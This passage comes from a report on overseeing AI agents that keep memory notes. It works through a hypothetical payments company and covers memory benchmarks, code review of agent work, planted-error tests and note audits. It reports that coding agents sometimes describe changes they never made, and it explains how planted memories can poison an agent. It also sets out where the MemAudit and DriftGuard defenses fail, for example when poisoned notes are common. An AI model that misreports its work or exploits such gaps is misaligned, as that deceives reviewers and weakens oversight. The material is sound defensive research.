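Meta's published results don't settle this. They cover only six tasks, and an agent can use fewer tool calls by skipping a necessary check, so fewer calls don't show that its answers were right. The rise in the files' quality scores, from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5, came from AI critics, who may have had no better way than the writers to know whether a rule was true, though Meta says it verified every file path the documents mention. A stronger trial would run the agents with and without the 59 files on a couple of hundred past changes, including ones where the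 unwritten rules matter, and count the correct results.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent that keeps its own notes has to guess what will be useful later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this problem as central to memory design and describes a process called dreaming, in which Claude reviews its memory between tasks to organize it and correct mistakes.

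In an Anthropic experiment, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 note files and earned one badge after about 10,000 steps, while Fable 5 had written 10 and earned four badges. The number of notes is evidently a poor measure of learning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have got further even without notes.

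Another case from the same game comes closer to a controlled test. Claude had recorded the wrong location for a building near a cave, so it misjudged its own position and kept returning to places it had already explored. During dreaming, it checked the note against the session record and corrected it. It then got through the cave, while a version with the uncorrected notes never did. At the payments company, one wrong note about which server handles settlements might do similar damage, and a memory-free copy would beat the agent on tasks that depend on that note.

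Anthropic also tested memory on about 350,000 internal documents from the company Stainless. InternetUA reports that Claude built a linked knowledge base over 128 sessions, and its accuracy on 25 questions rose from 13 to 48 percent. An employer should ask what a copy that could simply search the documents would have scored. A Korean account of the research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), gives such a comparison. On 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61 percent of the grading criteria with a wiki and search together, and 53 percent with search alone. With so few questions, either score could be off by as much as 19 points.

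The wiki seems to help most when an answer is spread across several documents. On merger questions of this kind, it met 87 percent of the criteria, compared with 73 percent for search (Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*). The Korean account reports no clear benefit on a task where one document usually held the answer.

### When the agent has the note but never sees it

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the memory-free comparison. In each puzzle, an agent has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Each of the 25 kinds of puzzle comes back eight times, after gaps and always with new grids, so the agent can reuse a rule it remembers but not an answer. The penalty is one unit for each worked example the agent asks for and each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle.

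Counting costs reveals learning that a success rate can miss, because an agent may solve everything and still need the same help every time. If U is the agent's average cost, U₀ the cost when its memory is wiped before each puzzle, and U* the cost with perfect memory, which pays only the first time it meets each kind of puzzle, then the share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and test it on new examples of the familiar kinds, and separately on 100 kinds it has never met. On each test, the share saved is

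S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

The payments company could count one point for every question the agent asks a colleague and every posting that finance rejects. If the memory-free copy averages 8 points a job over six months, the agent averages 5, and an agent with perfect memory would average 2, then L is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or 0.5. If the agent then averages 3 points on a later test and the copy averages 8, S is (8 − 3)/8, or about 0.63.

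Agents learned little under their standard instructions. GLM-5.3 Flash, running in an agent program called prime-agent, saved 0.25 on familiar puzzles. A crude program that stored the examples the same model had paid for, and showed them again for free, saved 0.44. Yet GLM had written down a rule for every kind of puzzle. Prime-agent displayed only six notes at a time and selected them before it knew which puzzle was coming, so it showed the model the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns.

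GPT-6 Luna failed differently in the same program. Notes carried over to the next session only if the agent marked them as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did. Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it, save it and reuse it. GLM's saving rose to 0.74, and GPT-6 Luna's was between 0.62 and 0.72 in three agent programs. The first author's employer builds agent systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the team has released the code and the records of every run.

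If the agent does no better with its notes than without them, it may have learned nothing, or it may have written down the right rule and never retrieved it. The company can check by rerunning the local tasks that the agent failed even though its notes contained the relevant rule, this time with the note pasted into the request. If there were 30 such tasks and the agent now passes 24, its main problem is finding notes. The other six probably require skill it doesn't have.

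Unread notes also pose a risk for the overseer. If a software update makes the agent read 20 notes instead of six, its behavior could change suddenly although it has learned nothing new. A company should repeat the comparison after changing the software that selects notes, even if the model and the notes stay the same.

### Learning in notes and learning in weights

None of the note-keeping agents in Continual-ARC became measurably better at unfamiliar puzzles, but training did improve a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Lenton and colleagues let Qwen play, used GLM-5.3 Flash to generate the action it would have taken at each point, and adjusted Qwen's weights to imitate those actions.

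| Learner | Saved on familiar kinds | Saved on new kinds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes with explicit guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored examples only | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The last column corresponds to specificity. The notes were almost entirely specific to the puzzles that produced them, while about half of the savings from training carried over to new puzzles. Part of what carried over was skill at operating prime-agent, which the untrained model handled so badly that it solved fewer new puzzles with it (18) than without it (31). After training, the model solved 47 to 52.

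If the same pattern holds in offices, an outside evaluator's tests of general skill should stay roughly valid for an agent that only writes notes, but an employer that retrains the agent's weights would need to have the tests repeated. The evidence is thin, because the puzzles are abstract, the models are fairly small, and the trained model had a stronger model to copy.

### Moving the notes to a new model

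Before an upgrade, the company should test the new model both with and without the old notes. Suppose it passes 64 percent of the local tasks without them and 74 percent with them. It does 12 points better than the current model without the notes, but the notes improve its score by only 10 points, compared with 26 for the current model. Switching now would lower the success rate from 78 to 74 percent.

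Notes can lose much of their value when a different model takes them over. Qwen3.5-9B saved nothing measurable when it played with notes from GLM-5.3 Flash, although GLM had left it more than 100 notes and files. Qwen saved 0.34 only when both models had the explicit guidance, and that was still less than half of GLM's 0.74. These notes went from a stronger model to a weaker one, so an upgrade may well go better.

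Newer models also write different notes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that on the database questions from *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 recorded only unverified guesses, while Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked, along with past answers and warnings about traps. If a company moved from the older model to the newer one, the newer model would start with the older one's guesses.

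The instructions for using memory may also need to change. Lorica reports that in Anthropic's experiments, more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. If the payments company's new model gains only 10 points from the notes, it would be worth rewriting the instructions and rerunning the test before attributing the small gain to the model or the notes.

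## Reviewing daily work when the agent knows the system better than the reviewer

Tests cover only a sample of an agent's work, so the company has to catch mistakes in the rest through review. Every day somebody at the payments company decides whether to accept a bug fix, a new refund rule or a release plan. That reviewer is usually an insider, and the review works as long as they know more about the company than whoever did the work.

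After six months, the agent may know the system better than its reviewer does. It can read every file in the settlement service in an afternoon, while the engineer reviewing its patch may know a third of them well. The agent also writes the summary that the engineer reads first. If the person who negotiated the refund procedure with the partner bank resigns, the agent's note may be the only record of what was agreed. A reviewer checking the agent's work against that procedure would then have to ask the agent what the procedure is.

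### When the author also writes the explanation

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared agents' descriptions of 23,247 code changes with the changes themselves. They found a clear mismatch in 1.7 percent, ranging from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. Among the faulty descriptions they sorted by hand, the most common fault, at 45 percent, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made. Their automatic score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labeled sample, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. Still, most descriptions seem accurate, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally agree with their code.

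Maintainers accepted only 28 percent of the mismatched changes, compared with 80 percent of the others, so blatant mismatches probably don't fool many people. The payments company would find it harder to catch a description that matches the code when both are wrong about the business, such as "posts unconfirmed refunds to 4410, as finance requires."

People often miss errors when nothing draws attention to them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. In earlier interviews, one user described checking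 an AI system closely at first, then stopping once it had done well. Reviewers have the same reason to relax when an agent has been right about refunds for five months.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. Output per active developer roughly doubled over the next ten months, from 21 changes a month to 44.

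The number of changes grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of changes. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

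Because volume rose so much, the shares alone don't show how the number of changes in each group grew. If the shares cover the same period as the volume figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, did not increase as a share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Compared with similar changes by the same author, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

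Much of the lost review may have been adding little, or the damage may not have surfaced yet, since a team can only revert a mistake that somebody notices. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but warn that their measures miss incidents, undetected defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. If reverts stayed flat at the payments company, that would be fairly good evidence about crashes but weak evidence about ledger codes, because a refund in the wrong account doesn't crash anything.

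### AI reviewers on company code

Automated reviewers are much better at finding bugs in public code than in company code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two repositories at one large company. The company repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. An AI reviewer sees a change without being told that it contains a bug, and succeeds if one of its five most serious findings matches the bug.

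Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent of bugs in public code, at a cost of about $3 per change. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7 percent. On the company repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5 points. (This reads the paper's percentage as points, the unit it uses for its other differences.) If Claude Opus 5 lost that much, it would catch about 46 percent of bugs.

Only 22.8 percent of the company bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent of the public ones. A reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program to find the rest. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Contamination may explain some of the remainder, since it can't have helped with the company's private code.

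The reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. An AI reviewer at the payments company could likewise read the line that posts to 4410 and see nothing wrong with it.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50 percent of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent. The 50 percent follows from the design, because half the public tasks use bugs that human reviewers had caught and half use bugs they had missed. The combined figure adds the 64.2 percent of the second half that the agent found to all of the first half. The 64.2 percent is the useful number because it shows that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that people missed. It is less certain that people and an AI reviewer would do as well working together. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews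 led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

### Which changes need a person

A company that skips human review whenever a change passes the automated tests may accept changes that a maintainer would reject. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three public projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others ignored the project's standards.

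The allowance for inconsistency was large because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. One reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

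A company can make such decisions more consistent by stating in advance what would block a change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that does this. A solution fails if it misses any criterion that maintainers would block a change over. The payments company would block a change over an unexplained change of ledger code, but not over an awkward variable name.

The choice of reviewer should depend first on what would happen if the change were wrong and nobody noticed for a month. A person should review anything that moves money, changes permissions or is hard to undo, however small the patch. The choice should also depend on whether a reviewer could see the mistake in the change itself. In CRBugBench, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds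 of file, and bug fixes. Yang and colleagues found that people were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and would leave only narrow, low-consequence changes to AI review alone.

Reviewers can also use the agent's own uncertainty to choose which work to check, if it is a reliable signal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach 76 percent reliability. For an agent that delivers 400 changes a month, the difference is about 38 reviews.

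Reviewers also have to be able to stop a change. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead. If the agent can release its patch while finance is still reading it, the payments company's review is only advisory.

### Evidence from the agent, and a reviewer who hasn't read its account

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking at finished output alone. For a refund change, the agent should therefore attach:

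- the source of each local rule it relied on, with a date, such as a policy page, a message from finance or one of its own notes
- its assumptions, for example that the partner bank confirms refunds within two days
- links to raw results, such as the ledger query and its full output before and after the change, and the test log from the build system
- anything relevant that it did not check

A rule that rests only on the agent's own note deserves more suspicion than one that finance published last month. The raw results matter because a summary can include a test that never ran. They also let the reviewer run a check whose result would differ if the agent were wrong, which in this case could be comparing the balance of 4417 with the bank's own list of unconfirmed refunds.

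All this evidence comes from the agent, which chose what to include. A second reviewer can avoid that influence by working from the original request, the change and the company's systems, and recording a verdict before reading the agent's explanation. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both said it worked as intended. Those reviewers were AI models, but the confident participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggest that people may be vulnerable too.

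A review without the explanation takes longer and will raise some objections that the explanation would have answered. To find out whether such a review is worth the extra time and objections, the company needs to know how many errors each reviewer catches.

### Planting known errors

The company can test its reviewers as it tests its grading model, by slipping deliberate errors into the review queue and counting how many they stop. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for checking AI judgments in science, which also works here. Testers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known error. At the payments company, an insider could take a correct refund patch, change 4417 to 4410, and have a copy of the agent write a persuasive description.

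The planted errors should break local rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. For five bugs that depended on unstated knowledge of a field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, but Claude declared it correct in all five reviews and complained about something else. A company that plants only textbook bugs would learn little about its reviewers' local knowledge.

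*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows how to prepare such a set. It uses 30 small code changes, 25 with planted defects and 5 without. Many of the defects break project-specific rules. For each defect, the researchers wrote an automatic check in advance and confirmed that it found the defect in the new code but not in the original.

A test of reviewers needs correct changes as well as planted defects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes how the builders of an AI research system tested its automated checks and AI reviewer with 65 planted defects and 69 correct changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. The AI models that detected the most defects also rejected the most correct changes, although most of those objections identified real weaknesses.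 The builders also checked the reasons for rejection and found that 44 of the AI reviewer's 46 rejections were for the planted defect. The reasons matter because a payments reviewer who rejects the refund patch over its formatting hasn't caught the wrong code.

As with test tasks, running a few cases repeatedly is no substitute for using more cases. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), one AI review method caught 22 of 24 planted defects and another caught 14. But the 24 were eight cases run three times each, and the difference was no longer significant once Kwon accounted for the repetition.

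Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, though not which changes contain them. The company needs a block that keeps planted changes out of the live system even if everyone approves them. Planted changes, like sealed test tasks, also have to stay out of the agent's memory store.

### One month of review at the payments company

Suppose the agent delivers 400 changes a month and three insiders have a total of 135 hours to review them. Dividing that time equally would give each change about 20 minutes. The company sorts the changes by risk instead.

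| Changes | Number a month | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger codes, settlement timing, permissions | 40 | Two people, one without the explanation, 45 minutes each | 60 |
| Ordinary code | 160 | One person, 20 minutes | 53 |
| Help text and other easily reversed changes | 200 | AI review, plus a person for a random 20, 20 minutes each | 7 |
| Planted errors | 10 | Same as the first row | 15 |

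After six months, the reviewers have seen 60 planted errors. The first reviewer, who reads the agent's explanation, caught 33 of them, or 55 percent. The second caught 15 that the first had missed, bringing the total to 48, or 80 percent.

Over the same period, the two found 19 real errors among 240 high-risk changes. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 24 errors (19 / 0.8), a rate of about 10 percent, and they missed about five.

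Let *p* be the chance that a change contains an error, *d* the extra share of errors that a second reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of the second review. The second review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

At 80 euros an hour, 45 minutes cost 60 euros. With *p* at 0.10 and *d* at 0.25, *L* has to exceed 2,400 euros. The margin of error on *d* is about 11 points, so the threshold could be between about 1,700 and 4,300 euros. A faulty rule that affects hundreds of refunds could easily cost more than that. For ordinary code, with a 20-minute review, a 3 percent error rate and the same *d*, the threshold is about 3,600 euros. If a typical mistake there costs 500 euros to fix, one reviewer is enough.

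The 80 percent is probably optimistic, because one in five changes in the high-risk queue contains a planted error, which may make reviewers more alert.

Under this plan, if the agent's output doubled and the review hours stayed the same, the high-risk changes and planted errors would take all 135 hours, leaving none for ordinary code. The company would then have to train more reviewers, accept more risk or limit how many high-risk changes the agent may submit.

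### Whether employees lose the ability to check

The share of errors reviewers catch depends on knowledge they may stop practicing. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so these students had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes another controlled study, in which developers who had used AI scored 17 percent lower on a comprehension test.

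However, the students with agents did no worse when they later had to extend their programs without one. They started from better code, which seems to have made up for understanding it less. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment which found that code written with AI help was no harder for new developers to maintain.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who use AI at work keep their skills and check its output. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but 89.8 percent said they always or often verify AI-written code. The study measured neither their skills nor how well their checks worked. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes a Microsoft study of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people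 with more confidence in their own skills continued to think critically. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that the developers planned the work and checked what agents produced.

These studies mostly measure how well people understand new code or rely on self-reports. None tests whether an accountant who has known the refund rules for ten years forgets them after a year of approving an agent's postings.

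Employees may also get less practice at repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, traced fixes to 6,774 merged agent changes in public projects. The odds that a change needed a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, though the rates were low (3.7 and 2.3 percent). The agent product that made the original change wrote 69.6 percent of the fixes to agents' changes, and people wrote 27.4 percent. An engineer who approves an agent's fix for a settlement bug may not learn how settlement works, as they usually would by tracing the bug by hand. People do still work on agents' code, and in a study of 508 agent-written files cited in the paper, they made 83.2 percent of all commits.

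The payments company can take some simple precautions until better research is available. For each important rule, it can name two employees who can explain it without asking the agent. Each month, it can have a different person reconcile one day's refunds by hand. When somebody resigns, it can go through the agent's notes on that person's area with them before they leave.

The company can also use planted errors to check whether its reviewers are getting worse. If it plants 60 errors each half-year and the first reviewers' catch rate falls from 55 percent in one period to 35 percent in the next, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop of less than about 18 points could easily be noise, so a slow decline would take years to detect unless the company planted more errors.

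## Inspecting what the agent has stored

Stopping a wrong posting fixes only that posting. If the error came from one of the agent's notes, the agent will keep making it until somebody finds the note. Suppose note 112 of the payments company's 300 is dated March 9 and reads, "The partner bank rejects bad refunds within two working days. After two days without a rejection, move the refund from 4417 to 4410." That was true in March. On September 1 the bank began confirming each refund in a daily file, and confirmation can take five days, so the lack of a rejection no longer means the bank has accepted the refund. The agent keeps applying the two-day rule, and on September 21 finance finds 31 unconfirmed refunds in 4410.

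An auditor can trace those refunds back to the note, or could have reviewed the notes and found it before it did any damage. Both methods start with a list of what the agent has stored.

### Listing the stores and tracing each note

The memory store is only one place to look. *Always-On Agents* also counts task lists, permissions, credentials, records that several agents share, and conditions that trigger an agent to act without a request. Even a single product can store what it learns in several places. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the editor's Copilot agent stores facts about a codebase in the cloud, an experimental option puts them in the project folder, and an older agent uses separate memory files.

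For the payments agent, the list might include the 300 notes, two context files, 14 saved scripts, six scheduled jobs, three access tokens and some wiki pages the agent has edited. The auditor copies all of it before anyone corrects anything. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can run the agent without the listed items and ask about things it could only have learned on the job. If it still answers that the risk team calls a held payment "parked", either the company's own documents explain the term or something is missing from the list.

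The next thing to inspect is provenance, the record of which session wrote each note, when, on what evidence, and with whose approval. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions to their evidence, found that memory systems rarely keep such a record. Outside software does most of the tracing, and the results are lost when the session ends.

*Using agent memory* explains that Anthropic's memory stores save a version at every change and record which session made each of the agent's changes. However, Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, except for the recent versions of notes that still exist. If the agent has reworded note 112 several times since March, the original wording may be gone by September, so the company should export the history every month.

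### Sorting and checking the notes

The auditor then sorts the notes by what they do, because each kind needs a different check.

| Kind | Notes | Example | Check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 140 | 4417 holds unconfirmed refunds | Ledger settings, the bank's documents |
| Procedure | 95 | Wait for the nightly reconciliation before a release | An insider who does the job |
| Preference | 45 | The finance lead wants totals in thousands | The person concerned |
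| Permission | 20 | The agent may reissue failed refunds under 50 euros | The access system and whoever can grant permission |

The auditor should check permissions first; they are the smallest group. A note can record that treasury once allowed something, but it shouldn't authorize the agent to do it today. Note 112 mixes a fact about the bank with a procedure that depends on it. The auditor should split the note so that somebody revisits the procedure when the fact changes.

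Software can check some facts, for example by looking up what 4417 is for in the ledger. If it handles 90 of the notes and insiders spend four minutes on each of the other 210, the audit takes 14 hours of their time. The audit might find 251 correct notes, 22 outdated ones, nine that were never right and 18 that nobody can confirm. The auditor should suspend those 18, at least where they affect money, instead of assuming they are true.

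Each note should state when it applies, and insiders should check that as well as whether the note is true. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. An AI judge traced 52 percent of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases the item was wrong, in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused a valid item, and in 28 it overlooked a better one.

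Lee and colleagues addressed this by linking every lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run, so that the agent could check the lesson. Over eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. The links also reduced failures on tasks the agent could usually solve without memory, from 6.5 to 4.5 percent. But the agent failed 9.7 percent of those tasks when the researchers ran it again without memory. Many failures that appear after someone adds a note would have happened anyway, so one bad run is weak evidence against the note.

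### Contradictions and expired notes

Suppose the agent learns the new procedure on September 10 and writes note 304 about it, but leaves note 112 in place. The next time it looks, it may find note 112 first. Murshed (2026) tested for this problem in *StaleBench*, using 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first 53 percent of the time, because the old and new versions match the question about equally well.

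Sorting the top two results by date put the current fact first 92.5 percent of the time. But the old version usually stayed in the results, which can make answers much less accurate. Murshed compared a store that kept only the latest version with one that kept everything, in a case where both put the same statement first for every question. When the statements had no dates, accuracy was lower with the full store, by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another.

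Removing the old version requires recognizing that two notes concern the same fact. With one common method, which overwrites the most similar stored note, the current fact ranked first for 86 percent of questions when every statement used the subject's full name, but for 51 percent when later statements used short forms, such as a surname. The payments company's notes might call the same bank "the partner bank", "the bank" or by its initials, so the auditor should settle on one name for each system and organization before searching for contradictions.

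Some contradictions are only implied. The September notice about a daily confirmation file, for example, doesn't mention a two-day rule. *STALE* (2026) tests agents on 400 such scenarios, in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it. Other notes may depend on the outdated one. If note 187 schedules a weekly report on the assumption that refunds settle in two days, it needs correcting too. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that records these dependencies and carries a change through to the dependent notes, although its test begins with the dependencies already marked. The system also keeps outdated memories as historical records, which would help here because an accountant reviewing April's books needs the rule that applied in April.

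Automatic expiry is a poor substitute for these checks. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. At the payments company, such a rule would delete a correct note about year-end refunds long before December, while note 112, which the agent uses daily, might never expire. Expiry by age also ignores whether a fact has changed. With a 30-day half-life, the confidence attached to every March note falls to about 1.4 percent of its original value after six months. An event, such as a letter from the bank, is a better trigger for rechecking every note about refunds.

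### Replaying a decision with one note removed

After an error, the company needs to know which note caused it. The agent had retrieved six notes before it moved one of the 31 refunds, and note 112 is only the most obvious candidate. The basic method of causal attribution is to remove one note, replay the task and compare the results.

1. Restore the ledger, chat, notes, software and model version as they were just before the decision, in a sandbox that can't move money.
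2. Replay the decision ten times with nothing changed, to see how often the error recurs.
3. Remove one of the six notes and replay the decision ten more times.
4. Put the note back, and repeat the third step for each of the others.
5. Replace the suspect note with an unrelated one of similar length, and then with a corrected version.
6. Rerun decisions that the agent got right, to see whether the change breaks any of them.

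The replays might give these results:

| Change | Wrong postings in 10 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Note 112 removed | 1 |
| Any one of the other five removed | 8 to 10 |
| Note 112 replaced with an unrelated note | 1 |
| Note 112 corrected | 0 |

A note's effect is the error rate with it minus the error rate without it. For note 112, that is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, with a margin of roughly 0.26. These tests take 90 replays, counting the first ten but not the sixth step.

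The method can fail when two notes support the same error. If note 203 repeats the two-day rule in other words, removing only one of the two notes leaves the error rate near nine in ten, so both seem harmless. The auditor has to remove them together. Testing all 15 pairs of the six notes would take another 150 replays, so it makes sense to start with pairs on the same subject. Removing a note can also make room for another that the agent wouldn't otherwise have seen. The auditor can avoid this by replacing the note's text in place.

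### MemAudit: finding the cause after harm

An attacker may also plant a bad note. The attacker may not need access to the memory store, since an agent can save a misleading lesson from an ordinary-looking request or a web page. The note may then have no effect until a relevant task comes up weeks later.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a way to find such notes once somebody has noticed the harm. For each harmful event, their system removes each retrieved memory in turn, replays the event and measures how much the harm falls. It also compares every memory in the store with those on similar subjects and gives a high anomaly score to those that contradict their neighbors. It combines the two scores, after putting them on a common scale:

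suspicion = 0.6 × (effect on the harm) + 0.4 × (anomaly)

It then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

The tests covered question answering and online shopping, with three models and a known attack that plants memories through normal use. In the shopping test, where planted memories steered the agent towards a particular product, the attack succeeded 80 to 83 percent of the time before the audit and never afterwards. In question answering, its success rate fell from 70 to 0 percent with GPT-4o and from 50 to 0 percent with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek it fell from 70 to 10 percent, though another table in the paper lists 0 percent for the same setting. Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference.

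Neither score worked well alone. With replay only, the attack still succeeded 28 to 48 percent of the time. The weights mattered too. Changing the 0.6 weight to 0.4 or 0.8 left success rates between 19 and 40 percent, and a company wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

The method also failed when planted memories were common. It removed the attack when they made up 20 percent of the store in question answering or 15 percent in shopping, but not at about 25 percent in either. At that level, the planted memories supported one another, so removing any one changed little. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole store in such cases.

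They don't report how many good memories the system deleted by mistake, although the agents evidently kept enough to do the tasks. They also didn't test legitimate notes that had gone out of date, which could distort the anomaly score. In mid-September, most of the payments agent's notes about refunds would still be based on the two-day rule, so the correct note, 304, would look like the anomaly.

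The system runs on an ordinary workstation and needs one replay for each memory the agent retrieved in each harmful event. Somebody must also notice the harm, and the company must be able to reconstruct which memories those were.

### DriftGuard: estimating the effect during service

Replaying every decision before the agent acts would be too slow. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do the replays in advance and train a small model to predict their results. (They use "memory drift" for harm that a bad memory causes, which is narrower than drift as this report uses the word.)

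For each retrieved memory, the system starts two runs from the same point, one with the original memory and one with a version that a language model has rewritten to remove anything suspicious while keeping the useful facts. The system records whether the rewriting changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy breach or made a failed task succeed. It does this three times and takes the majority result. With four retrieved memories, each decision needs about 15 runs to the end of the task.

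The small model learns to estimate the probability of each of the four results from what is known before the agent acts. During deployment, if any of these probabilities exceeds a threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

Pan and colleagues measured how many harmful memories the system catches when allowed to wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column is calculated from the other two.

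| Test | Harmful share of retrieved memories | Harmful ones caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, caught 53, 56 and 40 percent at the same false-alarm rate. DriftGuard is clearly better, but most of its flags would still be wrong because harmful memories are rare. On MPBench, about 19 of every 100 flags would point to a harmful memory. The flags can therefore help an auditor choose which memories to examine first, but they are too unreliable to use for deleting memories automatically.

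As an automatic defense, DriftGuard reduced the success rate of three kinds of attack from 20 to 77 percent down to 3 to 6 percent in three further tests. The agents also completed more of their proper tasks in every case. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, while the three rival defenses added 6 to 17 seconds. Running the replays during service would have taken about 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

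Pan and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each test, using examples for which they already had replay results. An employer would have to produce such examples from its own work. The system also processes one memory at a time, so it can miss notes that are harmful only in combination. It might well miss note 112 too, since the model is asked to remove suspicious instructions and a plausible rule about a bank doesn't look like one. If the company uses a tool like this, it should log the rewritten text, because otherwise the auditor will read notes that the agent never saw.

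### Products designed for inspection

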